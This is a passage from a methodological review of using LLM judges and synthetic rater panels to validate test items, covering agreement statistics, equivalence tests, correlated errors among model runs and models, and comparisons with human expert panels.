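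The judge and the panel also have to answer the same question. Chehbouni and colleagues show that this did not happen in some studies using SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate LLM judges. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. One later study used a three-point scale and also asked its model about spelling, punctuation and word choice. Another gave no definition and asked which of two summaries was more fluent. With test items, the experts and the model may answer the same question, but one that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from their answers. For example, if both approve the poem scenario when asked only about deception, their agreement doesn't show whether it measures flattery instead.

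Agreement between two raters is the strongest evidence of validity when they tend to make errors on different items. Suppose 20 of 100 items are bad, and the judge and the panel each approve all the good items and a fifth of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, they jointly approve about one bad item (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8) and agree on about 94 of the 100. If they make the same errors, they jointly approve four bad items and agree on all 100, so the perfect match is weaker evidence. The judge and the panel may share errors because both recognize an item from a famous questionnaire or are persuaded by the same wording. The judge can also share errors with the item's writer. A model that wrote the poem scenario because it treats flattery as deception will probably approve the scenario for the same reason, even without self-preference.

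The pool must also contain enough bad items to test whether the judge reliably catches them. Five is too few, because a judge that catches only 55% of bad items would still catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a detection rate below 90% with the same confidence would require the judge to catch 29 out of 29.

The most important result is whether an item is kept or dropped, and a high correlation can hide disagreement about that. Suppose five items have mean expert ratings of 1.2, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0 on a four-point scale, and a model rates every item one point higher. The correlation is 1, but a developer who keeps items with a mean of 3 or more would keep one item using the experts' ratings and three using the model's.

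Finally, the items used to compare the judge with experts have to resemble those it will rate afterwards. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) had models rate photographs of skin lesions. Every model they tried was an acceptable substitute for the human raters on colour, such as the presence of a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders in the same photographs. A judge that matches experts on short questionnaire statements may likewise fail on long scenarios for AI systems. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately and reporting how many the model passes.

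### Using models to check people

Researchers can also use models to check human ratings. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, re-examined three studies in which people had rated machine-written texts: explanations of fact-checks, summaries of meetings and reports on basketball games. Two other teams had repeated each study with closely matched procedures, but one confirmed the original results and the other contradicted them, and the organisers had no basis for deciding which to believe. Huidrom and Belz gave the same tasks to ensembles of three or four open models, using prompts as close as possible to what the human raters had seen.

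The ensembles agreed strongly with one another, and in all three cases they agreed more with the original study and the team that had confirmed it than with the dissenting reproduction. For the meeting summaries, nine ensembles correlated with the original at 0.89 to 0.97 and with the dissenting reproduction at −0.15 to 0.06. For the coherence of the basketball reports, two ensembles correlated with the original at 0.96 and 0.98 and with the dissenting reproduction at −0.63 and −0.55. Only the results for the grammar of the basketball reports were less clear. Huidrom and Belz suspect clerical errors. Scores that had lost their link to the texts would be expected to give a correlation near zero, and a reversed sign could give a strongly negative one. They also consider that a reproduction may have drawn an unusual sample of raters, while models trained on huge amounts of text come closer to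 the average opinion.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares average scores for only a few systems: three in the fact-checking study, five in the basketball study and seven in the meeting study. One of the seven was a set of summaries written by people, which the original raters and every ensemble scored highest. Without it, the published averages give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57 between the ensembles and the original study. All nine ensembles still correlate better with the original than with the dissenting reproduction, so a weaker form of the conclusion holds. The nine ensembles are also not independent, because each combined four models from the same six, so any two shared at least two models.

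For content validation, the method could be an inexpensive way to discover that one of two panels had read the rating scale in reverse. It cannot show that the other panel was right about the construct, because models and people may share a misconception.

### The alternative annotator test

Accuracy and kappa come with no agreed value above which a model may replace a person. Calderon and colleagues therefore compare the model with each human rater in turn and check whether it matches the remaining humans about as well as that person does. They recommend at least three humans and 50 to 100 items. With three experts who each vote to keep or drop 100 items, the test runs as follows:

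1. Set expert A aside. For each item, work out the share of the other experts who voted as the model did, and the share who voted as A did.
2. Credit the model with the item if its share is at least as high as A's, and credit A if A's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie credits both.
3. Average the credits over all items. This gives ρ_f for the model and ρ_h for A.
4. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost and effort that the model saves. If it is, the model "wins" against A.
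5. Do the same for experts B and C, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins when someone runs several related tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

For ratings on a numerical scale, the distance from the other experts' ratings takes the place of the share who agree.

Suppose the model is closer to the other two experts on 12 items, A is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.88, so A does better by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.055. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, which gives t = (0.06 − 0.20)/0.055 ≈ −2.6 and a p-value of about 0.006. The model therefore wins, even though A was closer more often. With the ε of 0.1 that they suggest for crowd workers, t is about −0.7 and the model doesn't win.

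Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' trials with ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. They allow a larger ε with experts because experts are expensive and reliable. But they also say that the choice should reflect how serious mistakes would be, which favors a smaller ε for item validation. A panel rates a few dozen items once, while a bad item stays in the test for years. A developer could reasonably choose 0.1 or less even with experts.

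The test assumes that the remaining experts are collectively close to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical votes, a judge that always reproduces the majority vote gets a perfect score, even when the majority is wrong. If only one expert notices a fault in an item, the test ranks that expert below a model that missed the fault on that item.

Weak human raters also make the test easier to pass. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted pairs of words by the relationship between them, and any two workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of the pairs and passed. In another, experts compared chatbot conversations and agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority on 68% but did not win against any expert, even with a more generous ε. Each expert had rated fewer items, which made a win harder to establish, but the contrast still shows that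 a pass means little unless the humans' own agreement is reported with it. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report that figure, and warn that someone could choose weak raters on purpose. The models in these trials date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the trials are more informative about the test than about what models can do.

Pools in which nearly every item is good cause a different problem. Human raters gave the summaries in SummEval the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top mark would pass. To correct for this, they weight each item by the inverse frequency of its majority verdict. If the majority approves 45 of 50 items, each approved item gets a weight of 50/45 ≈ 1.1 and each rejected item a weight of 50/5 = 10, so the two groups count equally. But reweighting reduces statistical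 power, so it cannot make up for a shortage of bad items. By their formula for the effective sample size, the 50 weighted items carry as much information as 18 unweighted ones, well below the 30 that the t-test needs.

Two further variants suit content panels. If some raters know more than others, as when an ethicist and a programming teacher both judge questions about programming, researchers can weight their votes differently. If only one true expert is available, researchers can recruit non-experts and check whether the model agrees with the expert more than they do. This comparison is easier for the model to pass if the non-experts are poor judges.

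Passing any of these versions means the model could replace one typical rater. But a CVR depends on the votes of a whole panel, and a model that does as well as one member may do much worse than ten members together.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Finding no statistically significant difference between a model's ratings and the experts' does not show that the two are interchangeable, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. A significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. Weak data will therefore usually produce a finding of "no difference", even if the ratings do differ.

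Suppose experts keep 16 of 20 items and a model keeps 18. The model keeps three items that the experts drop and drops one that they keep. A standard test for paired verdicts gives a p-value of 0.63, which is far from significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates runs from about −6 to +26 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with the model keeping a quarter more of the pool than the experts would.

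An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model's and the experts' pass rates differ by enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a gap would be too small to matter, say 10 points either way. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), must then reject both the hypothesis that the model's pass rate is at least 10 points higher than the experts' and the hypothesis that it is at least 10 points lower. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10 points, which it does not in the example. If the model and the experts really had the same pass rate and disagreed on a fifth of the items, a study would need about 170 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, more than most questionnaires start with.

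Two raters can have equivalent pass rates and still disagree about which items to drop. Each could drop a fifth of the items with no overlap. The alternative annotator test avoids this problem by comparing votes item by item. The test is one-sided, with ε as the margin, so it can show that a model is not much worse than a person but does not penalise the model for being better.

### Putting a model into a group of humans

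*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applies equivalence testing to the agreement within a group. Under this test, a model is a candidate substitute for a person if it can take their place without noticeably changing the group's agreement.

One test starts by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for a group of humans. It then replaces one person's ratings with the model's, leaving blank any item that person did not rate, and recalculates alpha. It puts that person back and repeats the swap for every other member. To see how much the results depend on the choice of items, the test uses bootstrapping, which draws random samples of items from the pool, allowing repeats, and recalculates every alpha on each sample. Both the human group and the mixed groups use the same samples, so a difference between their alphas cannot come from using different items.

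The equivalence margin also comes from human ratings. To set it, He and colleagues find the difference in alpha between the human group and a separate group of people who rated the same items, then multiply it by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. Two one-sided tests then check whether the average alpha of the mixed groups is within that margin of the human group's alpha.

He and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o mini on 100 films that people had rated from 1 to 5, and on 100 statements about COVID-19 that people had rated for truthfulness. As a control, they swapped in random ratings. A substitute passes only if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, so the table gives the larger of the two.

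| | Films | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random ratings | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Equivalence margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random ratings | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test for films but failed it for truthfulness, although it hardly changed alpha in either case. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the small margin and the greater variability of the results. They also note that, unlike the human raters, the model avoided "true" and "false" and kept to the middle of the scale.

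A bigger problem is that the group was too large for one bad rater to matter. On truthfulness, the random ratings lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the margin of 0.034, and came closer to passing than the model did. He and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of replacing one rater shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, so it is about a ninth as large in a group of 43 as in a panel of five. The test is therefore more sensitive in a panel of the usual size for content validation, although setting the margin would require two such panels to rate every item.

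Another problem is that the t-tests use the number of bootstrap draws as the sample size, so making more draws from the same 100 items shrinks the p-value without adding any information. On the films, p-values did tend to fall as the number of draws rose, which He and colleagues interpret as greater stability. It would be safer to check whether the middle 90% of the bootstrapped differences lies inside the margin. The recommended minimum of 80 items is doubtful too. He and colleagues calculate it by entering 0.95, apparently the confidence level, where the formula normally needs the corresponding value from the normal curve, 1.645. With that value, each draw needs 95 items instead of 32, and the minimum for the pool rises from 80 to about 240.

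The main assumption about the humans is that their level of disagreement is acceptable. Alphas of 0.2 and 0.1 mean that they agreed only slightly more than chance. Such low agreement is natural for taste in films, and a model whose ratings resemble theirs may be all that anyone wants. But if a panel is supposed to apply a definition, the same result would be a sign that the definition or the panel had failed, in which case a model whose ratings resembled the panel's would have failed too.

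### Correcting a model's ratings with a human subsample

Researchers need not choose between the model and the experts. They can have the model rate the whole pool and the experts rate a random part of it, then use the overlap to estimate how far the model's figures are off. Calderon and colleagues list several statistical methods of this kind, including prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. In the simplest version,

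corrected pass rate = model's rate on the whole pool − (model's rate on the subsample − experts' rate on the subsample)

Suppose a model passes 184 of 200 items, or 92%. The experts rate 40 of the 200, chosen at random, and pass 31 (77.5%), while the model passes 37 of the same 40 (92.5%). The model's pass rate on these 40 items is 15 points higher than the experts', so the corrected rate for all 200 is 92 − 15 = 77%. The experts would probably have passed about 154 items, 30 fewer than the model.

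The uncertainty depends on how the model's verdicts overlap with the experts'. If the model passed everything the experts passed, plus six of the nine items they dropped, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so the true figure for the pool could plausibly be from 67% to 87%. The experts' 40 verdicts alone would have given 77.5% with a margin of about 12 points. To match the precision of the corrected estimate without the model, the experts would have had to rate about 51 items. The model's 200 ratings therefore add about as much precision as eleven more items rated by the experts. They would add more if the model followed the experts' verdicts more closely, and none if it passed every item.

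Unlike replacing the panel, this correction does not require a good model. A poor model leaves the margin of error wide but does not bias the estimate, provided the subsample is random. If the experts rate only the items that look doubtful, the model will seem more lenient than it is, and the correction will be too large. The experts must also be competent, because the correction moves the model's figure towards their verdict, including any mistakes in it.

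The same calculation works for any average over the pool, including the S-CVI/Ave, but it does not change the verdict on any single item. In the example, the experts would probably drop about 30 of the 184 items that the model passed. Six of these are known because they were in the subsample. The correction does not identify the others, so a developer who wants to remove them still needs someone to read the items.

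## Statistical analysis of panels made of copies of one model

When every run of a model counts as a panel member, extra runs lower the critical CVR but add very little new evidence, so the usual thresholds accept many items that they should reject.

### Votes that are not independent

An item needs at least nine "essential" votes from a panel of ten to pass. If each rater has a 50% chance of voting "essential" and the raters vote independently, the item passes 1.1% of the time. If the raters are identical, so that all ten always cast the same vote, it passes 50% of the time.

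Most panels fall somewhere between fully independent votes and identical ones. Suppose a pool contains items with no real merit, but raters find the wording of some more appealing than that of others. Each item then has its own probability p of an "essential" vote, and raters vote independently once p is fixed. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every total from zero to ten "essential" votes is equally likely. An item needs nine or ten to pass, so it passes 2/11 of the time, or 18%. Averaged over the pool, each vote still has a 50% chance of being "essential", but the votes of any two raters have a correlation of one third, which is the variance of p (1/12) divided by the variance of a single vote (1/4).

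The table applies the exact critical values to all three kinds of worthless items. For panels of up to forty, these values come from Ayre and Scally.

| Raters | Votes needed | Passes, independent raters | Passes, correlation 1/3 | Passes, identical raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 18% | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 29% | 50% |
| 40 | 26 | 4.0% | 37% | 50% |
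| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 42% | 50% |

When raters are correlated, a bigger panel makes the test worse. As the panel grows, the required share of favourable votes falls towards one half, while the actual share settles at p, the item's probability of a favourable vote. In a very large panel, almost every item with p above one half therefore passes. With a correlation of one third, the smallest panel that can hold the error rate at 5% has 19 raters, and all 19 must vote in favour. A panel of 40 would need 39 favourable votes, instead of the 26 required when raters are independent.

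Repeated queries to one model show how that model tends to rate an item, but not how other qualified raters would vote, which is what a CVR is meant to indicate. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* describes its repeated queries as "procedurally independent", and in one sense they are, since no run sees another's answer. Ten runs are a random sample of the model's ratings of an item, and nine "essential" votes are good evidence that the model usually calls it essential. A psychologist who rated the item ten times, forgetting each rating before the next, would supply the same kind of evidence.

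Correlated votes are a problem only when the raters' errors are correlated. Competent raters working separately will approve the good items and reject the bad ones, so their votes will correlate across any pool of good and bad items. In the coin-flip examples, the items had no merit for raters to agree on, so all of the correlation came from shared errors.

### The effective number of raters

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of k raters has the same error correlation r, that smaller number is

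effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average of k independent raters has an error variance of σ²/k. A correlation of r between raters' errors raises this to σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is the error variance of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent raters. Ten raters with a correlation of one third therefore count as 10/(1 + 9/3) = 2.5 independent raters. Adding more raters never raises the effective number above 1/r, which is 3 here.

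The effective number of raters is a good warning sign but a poor basis for a new threshold. Looking it up in the table of critical values would be a mistake, because a panel of 2.5 is too small to pass any item. The correlation alone also does not determine how often a worthless item passes. If forty raters all copy one another on a third of the items and vote independently on the rest, their correlation is also one third, but they pass 19% of worthless items, compared with 37% in the table.

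### Six experts and ten copies

Adding copies of a model to a human panel makes the problem harder to see, because the total looks like the vote of one large panel. Suppose six experts split three to three on an item, which gives it a CVR of 0. If the developer adds ten runs of a model and all ten rate the item "essential", the count rises to 13 of 16 and the CVR to 0.63. A panel of sixteen needs twelve "essential" votes, so the item passes even though the experts are still evenly split. If the votes were relevance ratings, the I-CVI would rise from 0.50 to 0.81 and also pass its cut-off of 0.78.

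In this panel of ten model runs and six experts, the model's votes almost entirely determine whether an item passes. If all ten runs approve an item, it passes the CVR test unless at least five experts object. If all ten reject it, it fails even if all six experts approve. When the ten runs are counted as one rater, an item with 4 of 7 votes has a CVR of 0.14 and fails, because a panel of seven must be unanimous.

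Researchers can safely average runs of the same model with the same prompt, since every run estimates the same model's rating of the item. They should report the average as one rater's rating, along with the number of runs and how much the ratings varied. They should report the experts' CVR separately and compare only that CVR with the critical value. Boone and colleagues calculated the I-CVI separately for their human and synthetic panels before combining them. Researchers should interpret the separate figures, because a combined figure depends on how many synthetic raters they chose to create.

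### Repeated runs and temperature

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how similar the errors of repeated runs are. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Two answers from the same model to the same question had an error correlation of 0.91, so thirty runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs. The average of thirty runs typically had 1.7% less error than a single run. If the runs had been right on average about each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. When the runs read one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared did not change.

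*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found much the same when models voted on which of two answers was better. On one dataset, repeated votes had an error correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. When the paper predicted the accuracy of such juries, a calculation that assumed independence was typically off by 7.8 percentage points. One that let p vary between items, as in the uniform example but with a spread fitted to the measured correlation, was off by 0.8. If the same method is applied to the CVR with a correlation of 0.9, ten runs would pass a worthless item about 46% of the time, nearly as often as identical raters.

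Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable words, adds noise to the votes. This makes them less alike but does not remove the error the copies share. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature can increase a panel's effective number of raters while making its average rating less accurate. If A is the variance of the error that all runs share and B is the variance of the error that changes from run to run, the correlation between runs is A/(A + B), and the average of ten runs has an error variance of A + B/10. With A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, the correlation is 0.9, ten runs count as 1.1 raters, and their average has an error variance of 0.91. If a higher temperature raises B to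 0.9, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the ten runs count as 1.8 raters, but the error variance of their average rises to 0.99. The effective number increases because the formula compares the panel with a single run, and each run is now much noisier. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore accept a lower correlation as a sign of useful diversity only if the shared error falls and the team's answers improve.

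Experimental results match the arithmetic. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of the answers grew more than fourfold, but the teams' error changed by at most about 1%. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored thirty answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores rose from 0.07 points to 1.01, while the correlation between its average scores and the answers' known levels stayed at about 0.88. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores to the chosen temperature of 0.7. Each model's strictness hardly changed with temperature. The audit concludes that repeated scoring makes an estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

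High consistency between runs is weak evidence that a model's ratings are good. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in retrained models, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers three times at temperature 0 and gave identical scores 94% of the time. Its agreement with a second judge was much lower (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.63).

### Personas and rewritten prompts

Personas seem to have little effect on the accuracy of strong judges and to make weaker ones less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small models six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, and measured how often they graded answers correctly. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08 percentage points across the six. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 10 points with the lenient persona, and Phi-4-mini's fell by 12 with the strict one when it was allowed to reason at length. Two personas with the same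 accuracy could still make errors on different items, but researchers who want to count personas as separate raters would have to show that this happens by publishing the error correlation between them.

Changing how a model approaches the task may help more than changing its persona. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a five-model team a different template for breaking a question into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of prompts tested. Content panels could do something similar by prompting one run to list what an item might measure besides its construct and another to look for missing context.

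### Models from different companies

A panel of different models is better than a panel of copies, but the advantage is smaller than one would expect from the number of companies that made the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five of them would have been equivalent to about 2.0.

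The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. The unanimous verdicts are most relevant to content panels, because a small panel can pass an item only unanimously. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

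In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Two other studies found larger differences. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, reports 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports 0.67 and 0.53 for seventeen models answering questions about images. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between different models' forecasting errors was higher still, at 0.77.

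These papers calculate the effective number in different ways, so the last column of the table applies one formula to every correlation. *Hidden Clones* uses the whole correlation matrix and counts its seventeen models as 2.9 voters, whereas the formula above gives at most 1.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* counts three models as 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of models grows; for three models, the formula gives 1.2.

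| Source | Raters | Error correlation | Ten such raters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Runs of one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Runs of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Different models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Runs of one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models, estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |
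| *Hidden Clones* | Different families, images | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Nine models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.4 |

None of these studies had models rate test items. The closest task is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), where twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, much as a panelist compares an item with a definition. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because a mistake in the human rating appears as an error in every model. Kohli's estimate has the same problem to a lesser degree. All nine models were wrong about 51 sentence pairs, and 36 of these were in the third of the pool on which the annotators disagreed most. Still, on pairs where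 at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

More accurate models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be more alike. In a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure like Cohen's kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and they warn that this could undermine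 juries of LLMs. Today's models are much stronger than any in these two studies, and this trend gives no reason to expect that their errors have become independent.

When a question has no single correct answer, researchers can measure only how varied the answers are. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models to interpret fifteen invented psychotherapy cases. The sixteen models produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct interpretations per case on a standard diversity index, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of one model.

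A panel of different models can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the full panel did better than any single judge. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than teams made of copies of one model, though no lower error than the best model's team. Researchers may pool different models into one summary if they give each model one vote and report the error correlation with the summary, but they have no grounds for comparing that summary with Lawshe's critical values.

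### Human experts are correlated too

Experts who trained in one tradition have read the same textbooks and may overlook the same faults. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between judges and found that it depends above all on how strongly the cues they rely on are correlated with one another. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a large database of expert estimates at Delft University of Technology and found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's own judgements. When experts were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation gave better forecasts.

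This objection is correct, and it counts against the CVR itself. If ten psychologists' errors on worthless items follow the uniform example, they too will pass 18% of those items, which is more than a critical value of 0.80 is meant to allow. But the objection does not make copies of a model more informative. Experts' errors would need a correlation of about 0.9 to be as redundant as those of repeated runs of one model.

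The correlation between experts on a content panel remains unclear. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. But the comparison favours the humans, because the correct answer was the majority view of the same annotators, so as a group they could not be wrong. Kohli also drew the ten labels from the total counts for each item, without tracking who gave them, so the estimate cannot show whether people with similar training make similar mistakes.

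A fair comparison would need items whose faults are established independently of the experts and models, for example because the researchers planted them. Experts from at least two traditions and models from several companies would rate the same items, with each model rating them several times. The researchers would keep every rater's individual votes and calculate the error correlation for each kind of pair: experts from one tradition, experts from different traditions, runs of one model, different models, and an expert with a model. The correlation between experts and models matters for mixed panels, because a model that learned from the experts' literature may repeat their mistakes. The researchers would calculate correlations separately for good and bad items, since raters who approve everything are wrong about exactly the same items. Kohli's estimates became stable only at 200 to 300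 items, so such a study would probably have to combine items from several tests.

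## Direct comparisons of human panels and LLM panels

Researchers can test whether models can replace experts by having both rate the same items and comparing the CVR or I-CVI of each panel. Few have done this, and their panels and item pools were small.

### Twenty-five reading questions

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Assessing Content Validity*, Gurdil, Anadol and Soguksu (2025) had four people and four AI raters judge the 25 items of an English reading test. They calculated CVRs and I-CVIs for both panels, compared them with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and found no significant difference. They concluded that AI raters could replace human ones in some cases.

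The Wilcoxon test takes the difference between the two panels' values for each item, drops items with no difference, ranks the rest by size, and checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones. It can show that one panel is more lenient, but it can miss disagreement about which items are good. For example, if both panels unanimously approve 15 of 25 items, all four humans but only two AI raters approve another five, and all the AI raters but only two humans approve the last five, the differences cancel out. The p-value is 1, which looks like perfect agreement, but a developer who keeps only unanimously approved items would make different decisions about ten items depending on the panel used.

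With 25 items, the test can also miss a difference in leniency. Its exact form cannot reach the 5% level unless the panels differ on at least six items. If the AI raters approved five items that the humans rejected and gave the same ratings as the humans on the other 20, the p-value would be 0.0625. This would count as "no significant difference", even though the AI raters had approved a fifth of the items against the humans' judgment. To support replacing human experts, a study would need an equivalence test and item-by-item agreement.

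Panels of four are also unreliable. A single vote changes the CVR by 0.5, and even a unanimous vote cannot pass an item under the binomial calculation. Suppose a developer keeps unanimously approved items anyway, and 75% of all qualified experts would call a certain item essential. A panel of four will approve it unanimously 32% of the time, so two panels of equally good experts will reach different verdicts on it 43% of the time. A gap between four humans and four AI raters is therefore hard to interpret without a second human panel for comparison.

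### Two questionnaires about trust in doctors

Boone and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They wanted to measure trust between doctors and families in children's emergency and surgical care, where encounters are short and stressful. They defined trust as a patient's acceptance of a vulnerable situation and their degree of certainty that the doctor will act in their best interest, and divided it into competence, caring, communication and dependability. The families' questionnaire has 12 items on the experience of trust, 8 of them adapted from an established scale, and 10 on what builds trust. The physicians' version has 8 items on the experience of trust and 10 on what builds it.

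Raters scored each item's relevance from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more counted as approval. When Boone and colleagues compared the panels, they treated an item as relevant for a panel if at least two thirds of that panel approved it.

In the first round, raters saw each item next to its intended dimension of trust and judged the fit. The human panel consisted of an emergency pediatrician, a quantitative researcher and a representative of patients' families. Fifteen synthetic experts rated the families' questionnaire and nine rated the physicians'. In the second round, raters judged whether the items suited brief emergency and surgical encounters. Seven people and five synthetic experts rated the families' items, while five people and three synthetic experts rated the physicians'. The synthetic experts were all personas of Claude Sonnet 4.

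The two panels reached the same verdict on 20 of the 22 family items (90.9%) and 16 of the 18 physician items (88.9%) in the first round. In the second, they agreed on 20 of the 22 family items and all 18 physician items. Boone and colleagues chose Claude for the second round because its first-round ratings differed significantly from the humans' less often than those of GPT-5 and Grok 4. A model chosen at random might therefore have agreed with the human panel less often in the second round.

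### Almost no rejections

The items had already been checked a good deal before the first round. Many came from a scale with a good record, and a group of doctors and a researcher had sorted them into dimensions. Both panels approved nearly all of them, so they had little opportunity to disagree.

The votes can be inferred from the published means and standard deviations, because with three raters an item's I-CVI can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. For the ten items on what builds families' trust, the humans' I-CVIs averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This is only possible if all three people approved four items and two of the three approved the other six, so the human panel approved all ten. The same reasoning shows that it approved all 40 items in the first round, so the four disagreements in that round were items that only the models rejected. In the second round, the synthetic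 panel approved two items about families' experience of trust that the human panel rejected.

Over the two rounds, each panel gave 80 verdicts. The panels agreed on 74 (92.5%), but never on a rejection. Cohen's kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. The models missed both items that the humans rejected, but two items are very little evidence about how well the models detect bad items. A judge that catches 78% of bad items would miss two out of two about 5% of the time.

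The four items that only the models rejected are also hard to interpret, because there is no independent evidence of which panel was right. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. On the ten items about building families' trust, 80% of the human votes were to approve. If every vote had an 80% chance of approval, a new panel of three people would reject about one of the ten items. The models rejected two, so they may have differed from the human panel only slightly more than another three people would have.

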